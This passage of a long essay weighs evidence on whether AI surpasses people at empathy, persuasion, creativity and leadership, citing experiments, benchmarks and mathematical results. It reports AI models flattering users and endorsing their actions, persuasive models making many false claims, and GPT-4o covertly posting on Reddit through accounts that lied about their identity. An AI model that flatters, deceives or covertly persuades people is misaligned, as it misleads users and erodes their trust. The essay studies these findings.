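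The evidence on everyday companionship is less encouraging. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether ChatGPT used voice or text, but not how long people used it, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more.

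Excessive agreement is a more specific danger. Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that unconditional support from an AI could reinforce harmful behaviour. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with an overly agreeable model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers higher.

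That last result casts some doubt on all the experiments that measure empathy by ratings. A reply that tells a man his wife is being unreasonable may score well for validation and still harm his marriage. A good friend or therapist sometimes has to say something unwelcome, so a rating taken five minutes later is a poor measure of whether the reply helped. Training on such ratings can make the problem worse. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, and concluded that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

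A better study would randomly assign people with depression to a human therapist, a chatbot, or a chatbot under a therapist's supervision for six months, and follow them for another year. Interviewers who didn't know which treatment each person had received would measure their symptoms. They would also ask partners and friends how the person was treating them, and record every crisis that the therapist or chatbot had missed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, the study would need about 400 people in each group. If the chatbot's users recovered as well as the therapists' patients and got on as well with their families, AI would have matched professionals both at sounding kind and at helping people.

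## Whether AI is a better persuader than people

Persuasion is easier to measure than comfort, because an experimenter can ask for someone's opinion before and after a conversation. In typed conversations with paid volunteers, AI now changes opinions more than expert human persuaders do. There is little sign of it changing many minds outside such experiments, mostly because few people will talk to it for long.

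### Champion debaters against language models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence, from four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or one of six language models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

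A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is how much closer the persuaded group ended up to the persuader's side than the control group did. This comparison excludes any change that comes just from answering the same questions twice or enjoying a chat.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
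| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Another eight hours of research and eight of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

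These were strong opponents. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers, who worked for a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, the best, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points, while the AI models averaged 13.9 in the same experiments. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on which group of human persuaders the person belonged to. AI therefore seems to be superhuman at changing strangers' opinions in short typed conversations. Altman had forecast that this would happen before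 AI had superhuman general intelligence. But nobody has given politicians or star salespeople the same test.

The AI was still more persuasive after debaters were coached. Forty-three of the debaters came back to practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but they moved people only one point further, which could be chance. In an analysis that compared each group with the AI in its own experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

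### Whether speed counts as skill

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. With these limits, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points and it tied with the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI usually wins because it supplies more information. They used software to count the checkable claims in each conversation. The AI made about 37 at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of people and models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. False claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims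 were false.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters were just as persuasive as the slowed AI while making only four or five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many, so each of their claims was apparently more persuasive.

Whether the AI's speed counts as skill depends on the purpose of the comparison, as with Ace's fast reactions. Someone who wants to know whether a machine is better at judging what will convince a particular person should look at the slowed AI, which matched very good humans but did not beat them. Speed and knowledge are also hard to separate, because typing fast would not have persuaded anybody without something to say, and recalling 37 relevant facts is a skill that debaters train for.

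The rules of the chat probably made speed matter more than it usually does. Participants couldn't paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including thinking time, but people speak at roughly 150. In a spoken conversation the AI would have to slow down to a pace a listener could follow, so its advantage should shrink. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, so a human face and voice may not help human persuaders much.

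Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who finds the results reassuring. He argues that if facts persuade people, that is good news about how reasonable they are. The results are less reassuring if people can't tell which of the claimed facts are true.

### Donations and lasting effects

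The fourth experiment tested whether people would donate money. Eighteen canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had collected £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who had talked to Claude gave about 21p more.

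In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that these sums are too small to reveal much about real donations. This is reasonable, since someone who gives away 20p of an unexpected bonus may still refuse to set up a monthly payment. But the objection also applies to the canvassers' 7p, so it doesn't explain why Claude raised three times as much.

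Most of the change in people's opinions faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

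The AI kept a lead of about 1.5 points, and participants probably weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a persuader who needs people to vote or give months later would probably have to talk to them again, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Which models persuade best

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain where this ability comes from. Its experiments tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. They did not include human persuaders, so the results only compare the models with each other.

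Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. The further training that developers give a model could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different further training were 3.5 points apart. Adapting a small open model specifically for persuasion raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Giving models personal information about the people they talked to added less than half a point on average, which is surprising given years of concern about political messages tailored to each voter.

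These results fit the view that feedback determines which skills machines learn first, because training on changes in people's ratings made the small model more persuasive. They fit less well with the view that persuasion comes with general intelligence, because making models larger added less than training them for persuasion. The AI's later victory over debaters also shows that it is possible to be more persuasive than trained people in this kind of conversation. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and measuring opinions on public policy hardly tests that.

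The share of claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower in the more persuasive version of GPT-4o. However, telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that a model trying to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, the errors are a side effect of making so many claims, and a developer could perhaps reduce them without making the model much less persuasive.

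### Why elections look different

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps. People have to receive a message and then accept it. The experiments with debaters and canvassers measured only the second step, because the researchers paid everyone to have the conversation.

In Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist's argument is that AI fails at the first step.

 

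Tadepalli's main evidence is the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This argument from the polls is weak, because advertisements are not conversations and polls can be wrong for many other reasons. Tadepalli's evidence about text messages is more useful, because the AI held conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns used chatbots to text voters. One campaign told reporters that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted had responded.

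Other figures are similar. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, a group supporting a candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court texted more than 1.1 million people, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a company that sells such chatbots says that 5% to 10% of people respond, but also that 2.5 million messages led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages.

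A rough calculation shows how much the low response rate matters. Suppose that everyone who responds has a conversation as effective as those in the experiments, and that nobody else changes their mind:

- Soon after the conversation, the average effect is 1.7% × 13.9 points, or about 0.24 points per voter contacted.
- Months later, it is 1.7% × 1.9 points, or about 0.03 points per voter contacted.

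Even these numbers are probably too high, since many people who reply to a text soon stop. A human canvasser with an effect of 6.9 points could match the 0.24-point shift by getting 3.4% of voters to talk. No poll could detect a shift that small, so the midterm results are about what one would expect even if AI is as persuasive as the experiments suggest.

A small effect can still be worth paying for if it is cheap. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports Chen and colleagues' estimate that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign but not revolutionary.

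Foreign influence operations have also had little success. Tadepalli notes that OpenAI's first report on groups using its models for propaganda covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Some of the groups had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But these operations date from 2024 or earlier, when models were less capable. They are also only the ones OpenAI caught, and a more successful operation might be better hidden.

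### Persuasion by an everyday assistant

An AI company could reach millions of people through its existing chatbot, without texting strangers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of such a chatbot quietly taking sides. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they switched some participants to a version that argued against each person's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

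Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from no effect. One openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1% of voters, compared with about 21% for the open conversation.

One reason for the difference is that 40% of the participants with the biased chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers encouraged everyone to discuss the economy. But Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who saw the arguments, perhaps because a brief aside in a conversation about something else is easy to ignore. Participants also found the biased chatbot less neutral and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried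 harder to persuade its users might lose customers.

The experiment shows that the results of paid conversations are a poor guide to how well a chatbot persuades people in everyday use. It had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether a person could have done better under the same restrictions.

Linch weighs the same conflict between laboratory and real-world results, and estimates that AI is currently somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. Persuasion here includes building relationships, attracting attention and inventing new ideologies, as well as changing opinions in a chat. Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently small impact on the world than to the experiments, but admits considerable uncertainty.

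Linch discusses a case that suggests the opposite. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and its accounts did better than about 98% of users. The people there had not agreed to be in an experiment, but they had asked for counterarguments, and some of the accounts lied about who they were. The result therefore shows how well AI can persuade a receptive audience when it is free to deceive them.

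Linch's estimate is reasonable if persuasion includes getting people to listen, but it is probably too low as an estimate of how well AI argues once people are listening. A well-known politician already has an audience, and a chatbot without one may lack reputation and access more than skill.

### Selling, collecting debts and bargaining

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales chatbot against the staff who answered customers' messages on 20 websites. Of the visitors who chatted with the bot, 11.26% bought something, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. The chatbot was no better at selling, but each conversation cost 1.8% as much. Tannenbaum works for the company that makes the chatbot, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

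Getting people to do something unpleasant may be harder for AI. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some borrowers who had missed a payment to AI phone callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. People then took over the AI's calls and recovered most of the difference, but a gap of almost one point remained a year later.

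Borrowers were less likely to promise payment to an AI caller than to a human one, and less likely to keep the promise if they made one. The AI callers dated from around 2021, so current models would surely handle the conversations better. But if people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, more fluent conversation may not be enough to get them to pay. These results are some of the best evidence for the contingent version of the view that excellence depends on being human.

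In negotiation, each side also has to decide what to give up. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of negotiation research, describes an experiment in which groups of language models and groups of people created about the same total value. The models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people demanded more and were refused more often. Being refused less often doesn't necessarily make someone a better negotiator, because an offer that everyone accepts may be too generous.

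Using AI to help people negotiate has had mixed results. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared groups whose members had an AI adviser, an AI coach, or an AI that negotiated for them. Only the last arrangement seemed to improve the groups' results, by about 16%, and this could be chance given that the study made three comparisons. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), two people first reached a deal. An AI then asked each of them what they wanted and proposed changes that might benefit both, which they could accept or reject. This improved outcomes, but the AI was a trusted go-between, so the result doesn't show that it could out-bargain anyone.

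This research includes few professional negotiators. The people in *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, were students, though they had taken a semester of business-school classes on negotiation.

### A trial with real voters

A field trial could measure AI's skill in conversation separately from its ability to start one. According to NPR, a person writes the first text message in almost all campaigns, and the AI takes over when a voter replies. Researchers could send every voter the same first message, saying that either a person or an AI might answer. When a voter replied, they would randomly assign that voter to an AI, a trained canvasser, or a conversation about something other than politics. A separate survey firm would ask the voters for their opinions some months later.

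The trial would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.5-point lead that AI kept in the laboratory, it would need follow-up answers from about 2,800 people in each group, assuming that opinions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. If 1.7% of voters replied and half of those answered the follow-up survey, the researchers would have to text about a million people, slightly fewer than the Wisconsin campaign texted.

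In a second part of the trial, people and AI would each try to start conversations in their own way. Both could phone voters, for example, and people could also knock on doors. The researchers would measure the effect on everyone contacted, including those who hung up or closed the door. If canvassers got three times as many voters to talk as the AI did, they would change more opinions even if each of their conversations had only half the effect.

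## Whether AI is more creative than people

Creativity is harder to measure than persuasion, because people sometimes take decades to recognise that a new idea was good. On short tests of imagination, language models do better than the average person but worse than the most creative people. Readers prefer some AI prose to the work of trained writers, and in 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. But AI has mostly written in styles and worked on questions that people came up with, and it is still bad at judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

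### Three ways of having a new idea

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, defined creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are both novel and valuable. An idea can be new to the person who has it, or new in history. A child who thinks up a century-old pun has been creative in the first sense, but a machine would have to be creative in the second to exceed the best people. Boden distinguished three ways of reaching a new idea:

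- **Combining familiar ideas.** William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- **Exploring a style.** A composer writes new music within accepted rules, as Mozart did for most of his career.
- **Changing the rules.** Chemists thought of organic molecules as strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. His idea opened up a branch of chemistry that others explored for many years.

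The last two overlap, since even an amateur painter changes a style slightly.

Boden thought that combining ideas, which people find easiest, would be the hardest of the three for machines. A program could combine ideas endlessly, but it lacked the knowledge to pick out the good combinations. To see why Macbeth's image of sleep that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care" works, for example, a program would need to know that knitting can mend a sleeve as well as make one. The best joke program Boden knew of produced riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Language models have since learned a great deal about knitting, sleep and Shakespeare from text, so lack of knowledge is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2009.

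### Ten unrelated words

Psychologists often test divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the alternative uses test, people list uses for an everyday object such as a brick. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives building a house as a typical answer and a paperweight as a more creative one. Raters have to judge the answers, and their tastes differ.

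In the divergent association task, people write down ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program, rather than a rater, measures how far apart the words are in meaning. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on which other words tend to appear near it in ordinary text. Similarity is close to 1 for words with similar lists and close to 0 for unrelated words. The score is 1 minus the average similarity of all the pairs (*CreativityPrism*, 2025), and researchers often multiply it by 100.

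A three-word version with invented similarities shows how this works:

| Words | Similarity of each pair | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, theorem | 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.30 | 70 |
| cat, volcano, theorem | 0.10, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.07 | 93 |

Replacing "dog" with "volcano" adds 23 points. A full list has 45 pairs, so one poor choice matters less.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people on this task. Several models released between 2023 and mid-2025 beat the average person, but none matched the average of the higher-scoring half of people. GPT-4's best result, at a setting that makes its word choices more random, was higher than 72% of the human scores. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top half's average is at about the 79th percentile, so GPT-4 came fairly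 close.

An earlier result was much more favorable to AI. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outperformed 96% of people when it always chose the likeliest next word. But with that setting, a model gives practically the same list every time, so the result may depend on one good list. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed many such comparisons. In most of them, models scored between 0.5 and 2.6 standard deviations above the average person. At those scores, a typical model answer is better than 69% to more than 99% of people's answers, a range so wide that the choice of test must matter a great deal. In the large studies, the best people still outscored the models.

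The word task also measures only half of creativity, because a list can score well by being unusual, whether or not the words are useful. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary might do well. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) therefore compares language models with two baselines that involve no creativity. One picks random words, and the other exploits the scoring method. Psychologists use the test because people who score high also tend to do well on other creative tasks and on some kinds of problem solving, but the same connection may not hold for machines. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had three high-scoring models write haiku and film synopses, and people's writing covered a wider range of meaning than the models' did.

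### Prose that trained readers prefer

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested writing more directly. They asked graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Then 28 people with creative-writing degrees and 516 other college-educated people compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

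The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The table gives the chance that a reader chose the AI's passage. The figures for instructions alone follow from the published odds ratios.

| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
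| General | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

Trained readers clearly preferred human writing to the passages AI wrote from instructions alone, but after fine-tuning they preferred the AI's passages, narrowly for quality and strongly for style. This was partly because fine-tuning removed habits such as clichés, which trained readers disliked but general readers didn't seem to mind. An AI-text detector caught 97% of the passages written from instructions alone but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The amount an author had published made little difference, and the median cost was $81 per author.

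The human baseline is strong but well below the best in the world. Nobody compared the AI's version of Han Kang with a new page by Han Kang, and the human writers had to imitate someone else's voice instead of using their own. A 450-word passage also doesn't test whether a writer can hold a plot together for 300 pages. In Boden's terms, the fine-tuned models explored styles very well, but the authors whose books they learned from had invented those styles.

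Prizes and sales are weaker evidence. Rie Qudan said that about 5% of the novel that won her Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024 came word for word from ChatGPT, but the other 95% was hers. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that AI-generated books have become popular on Amazon's Kindle store, but this could reflect their low prices and the large number of them as much as their quality.

### Poems and pictures with a label

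The readers in that experiment didn't know which passages came from a machine. Most book buyers would expect to know, and being told often affects readers' judgments enough to matter. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave non-expert readers poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The readers identified the source correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Other readers rated the AI poems higher overall, but gave any poem lower ratings when told that AI wrote it. Porter and Machery suggested that readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, a quality critics might not value.

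In a 2023 experiment, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people only AI-generated pictures but randomly labelled some as human work. People rated the pictures with the human label as more beautiful, more profound and worth more.

These experiments show that machine-made work that wins a blind comparison does less well when raters know a machine made it. A simple vote is an unreliable test of creativity, since the same poem can win or lose depending on its label. The experiments can't show whether the raters were prejudiced or were responding to something that matters about human authorship.

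### Better stories that are more alike

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Raters found stories by people who could get up to five AI ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than those by people who worked alone. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test that asks for ten unrelated words gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another.

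The same thing happens when models work alone. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* notes that a single AI story may seem creative, but a collection of them is highly uniform. The word lists in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' experiment are an extreme case. GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. At those rates, two of the model's lists would both contain "ocean" about 81% of the time, while two people's lists would both contain "car" about once in 5,000 pairs.

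This matters little to someone who wants one good bedtime story, but more to a publisher with a thousand submissions or a research field in which everyone asks the same model for ideas. A person with an idea nobody else would have had is more valuable to a group than their individual score suggests.

Developers can recover some of the variety. Making GPT-4's word choices more random both reduced the repetition and raised its scores. Fine-tuning on 30 authors produces 30 distinct styles, but those writers created the styles. Neither method shows that a machine can produce a wide range of good styles of its own.

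### Discoveries in mathematics

Mathematics is a better place to look for historic novelty, because a proof of an open problem is new and anyone with the training can check it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry by Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. In his best arrangement, a square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could reach *n* to the power of 1 + ε, for any fixed ε above zero, once *n* was large enough.

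The model found arrangements that do. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues simplified the model's proof and got an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is far too small to notice in a drawing, but any fixed ε above zero disproves the conjecture.

The grid corresponds to a simple number system, and Erdős got more unit distances from it by using more and more prime numbers. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved through an endless series of larger number systems. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, had tried to find a counterexample. He had thought of increasing the size of the number system, but found it "very scary" because such attempts are hard to think through and often fail.

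The nine disagreed about how original this was. Arul Shankar thought the model had shown it could have ingenious ideas of its own. Melanie Matchett Wood thought a group of experts would have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for it, though nobody had a reason to. Thomas Bloom explained that people had missed it because a mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, doubt a conjecture that nearly everyone believed, persist with an unpromising construction and know a distant branch of number theory. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

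To make such judgements more exact, Timothy Gowers proposed measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, the first two hints might be "look for a counterexample" and "generalise the best known construction", which are standard advice. Will Sawin suggested a more specific third hint, about increasing the size of the number system. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for the proof people found for a related problem in 2010. By this measure, the model was very persistently exploring ideas that mathematicians had already developed. Gowers also expected that AI would soon solve problems that would be harder to explain away.

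The next famous result came in July, when people working with Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It held that if such a rule can always be undone among nearby points, it can be undone everywhere. The counterexample takes three numbers and returns three. It can always be undone among nearby points, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the starting point can't be recovered from the result.

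Anyone who knows calculus can check the counterexample in minutes, but it was hard to find. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that more than a thousand terms have to cancel exactly, which makes a lucky find by brute force very unlikely. Mathematicians later worked out why it works. A typical cubic expression is the product of three simple factors, and there are three ways to split it into one factor and the product of the other two, so three starting points give the same result. Any algebra student knows the ingredients, so the example looks like a brilliant combination of old ideas. Even so, Tao couldn't find a fully satisfying geometric reason for one step. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited the mathematician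 Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

Results from the autumn suggest that AI can do more than find surprising counterexamples, like the one to the unit distance conjecture, which people had assumed was true. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, such as towns that need power lines. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers checked and simplified the work.

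Anthropic and OpenAI also proved a conjecture from the 1970s that certain calculations need far more additions and multiplications than others. Mathematicians had developed a research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, partly to work on a closely related question, but neither company's proof uses it. Both proofs ultimately rely on diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book".

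The best candidate so far for a new kind of idea is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Earlier work relied on a few known codes, which spread information out so that errors show up. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). She also found the paper almost unreadable and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. The code may turn out to be a useful new concept or a clumsy device that is useful only in this proof.

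AI is now superhuman at many well-defined mathematical problems, since it has succeeded where the best people had failed. Wood warns that a list of successes leaves out the faulty proofs that models presented as correct. This is a good reason to distrust unchecked proofs, but it doesn't make the checked ones less creative.

### Having ideas and judging them

People chose nearly all of these problems. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and in 2009 Aaronson and a colleague posed a conjecture that AI proved in November, as he describes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, says that a person picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best AI results have come from working through whole lists of problems.

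*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where one scored clearly higher than the other and the researchers were confident in their scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

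With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, but it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight on those pairs to how directly a proposal answered its question. If so, better instructions might close part of the gap.

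Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE. This suggests that carrying out a task and judging a proposal are partly separate abilities. The scores are too uncertain to rank the models against one another.

The test counts the researchers' judgement as correct, so a model with better judgement would lose marks for disagreeing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reduces this problem by also comparing models' ideas with later research. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers published in 2026. The models took up the same topics and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know the source rated the AI proposals below the human papers, especially on their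 chances of success. The proposals that resembled no human paper were rated lowest. If the models had been finding good ideas that people had overlooked, some of these proposals should have been rated highly. But experts can also underrate a new idea, as doctors did when Ignaz Semmelweis told them to wash their hands.

AI agents do much better at research when they can test whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced them significantly. Public tests already existed for these behaviours, so the agents could measure how well an idea worked.

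Machines can exercise some judgement as well as invent, because solving a hard problem requires judging which approach looks promising. According to Shankar, who read the notes that OpenAI's model produced while working on the unit distance problem, the model went quickly through a huge variety of ideas, then pursued the crucial one methodically. That shows good judgement about how to reach a known goal, but models seem to lack judgement about which goals are worth having. The two abilities are separate in people too, since many excellent problem-solvers never ask an important question.

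### What changing the rules would look like

The view that feedback and data decide the order in which AI gains skills explains these results best. AI is strongest in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, and it writes convincing prose in styles with plenty of examples. It is weakest at judging value that no test can measure quickly. The results also partly support the view that general intelligence brings every other skill with it. That view predicted that creativity would arrive with research ability, and in mathematics it did, but its supporters still have to explain why good taste in research didn't arrive at the same time. Moravec's argument fits the results in mathematics but hardly applies to the other results.

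Researchers could test rule-changing creativity by training a model only on texts from before 1865, when Kekulé published his ring structure for benzene, and seeing whether it proposes the ring when given the chemical evidence. They would have to avoid hinting that the usual assumption was wrong, since knowing to look for a different shape is most of the discovery. The main difficulty is that so little text survives from before 1865 that the model might fail for lack of general ability. A later cutoff, such as 1950, would provide more text and several other discoveries to try.

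A test on new work would take longer but give stronger evidence. Kekulé's ring mattered because other chemists could do so much with it. Researchers could list the concepts that AI systems introduced in 2026 without being asked for them, and a similar number of new concepts from people. Ten years later, they would count how often mathematicians had used each one on problems it wasn't designed for. The code in the Unique Games proof could be the first entry. For fiction, publishers could release AI novels in unfamiliar styles under pen names, alongside first novels by people, and see which ones other writers imitated.

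## Whether AI can lead people and organisations

A research director has to choose which questions a laboratory works on, and models are still poor at that. Leaders also have to coordinate a group's members, motivate them and get them to accept the leader's authority. Someone who is good at deciding what a group should do may be bad at the rest. For example, a brilliant strategist may have no followers. AI has done best at coordinating so far. It has lost money in most of the real shops it has run, and many people would still rather have a human boss.

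### Measuring what a leader adds

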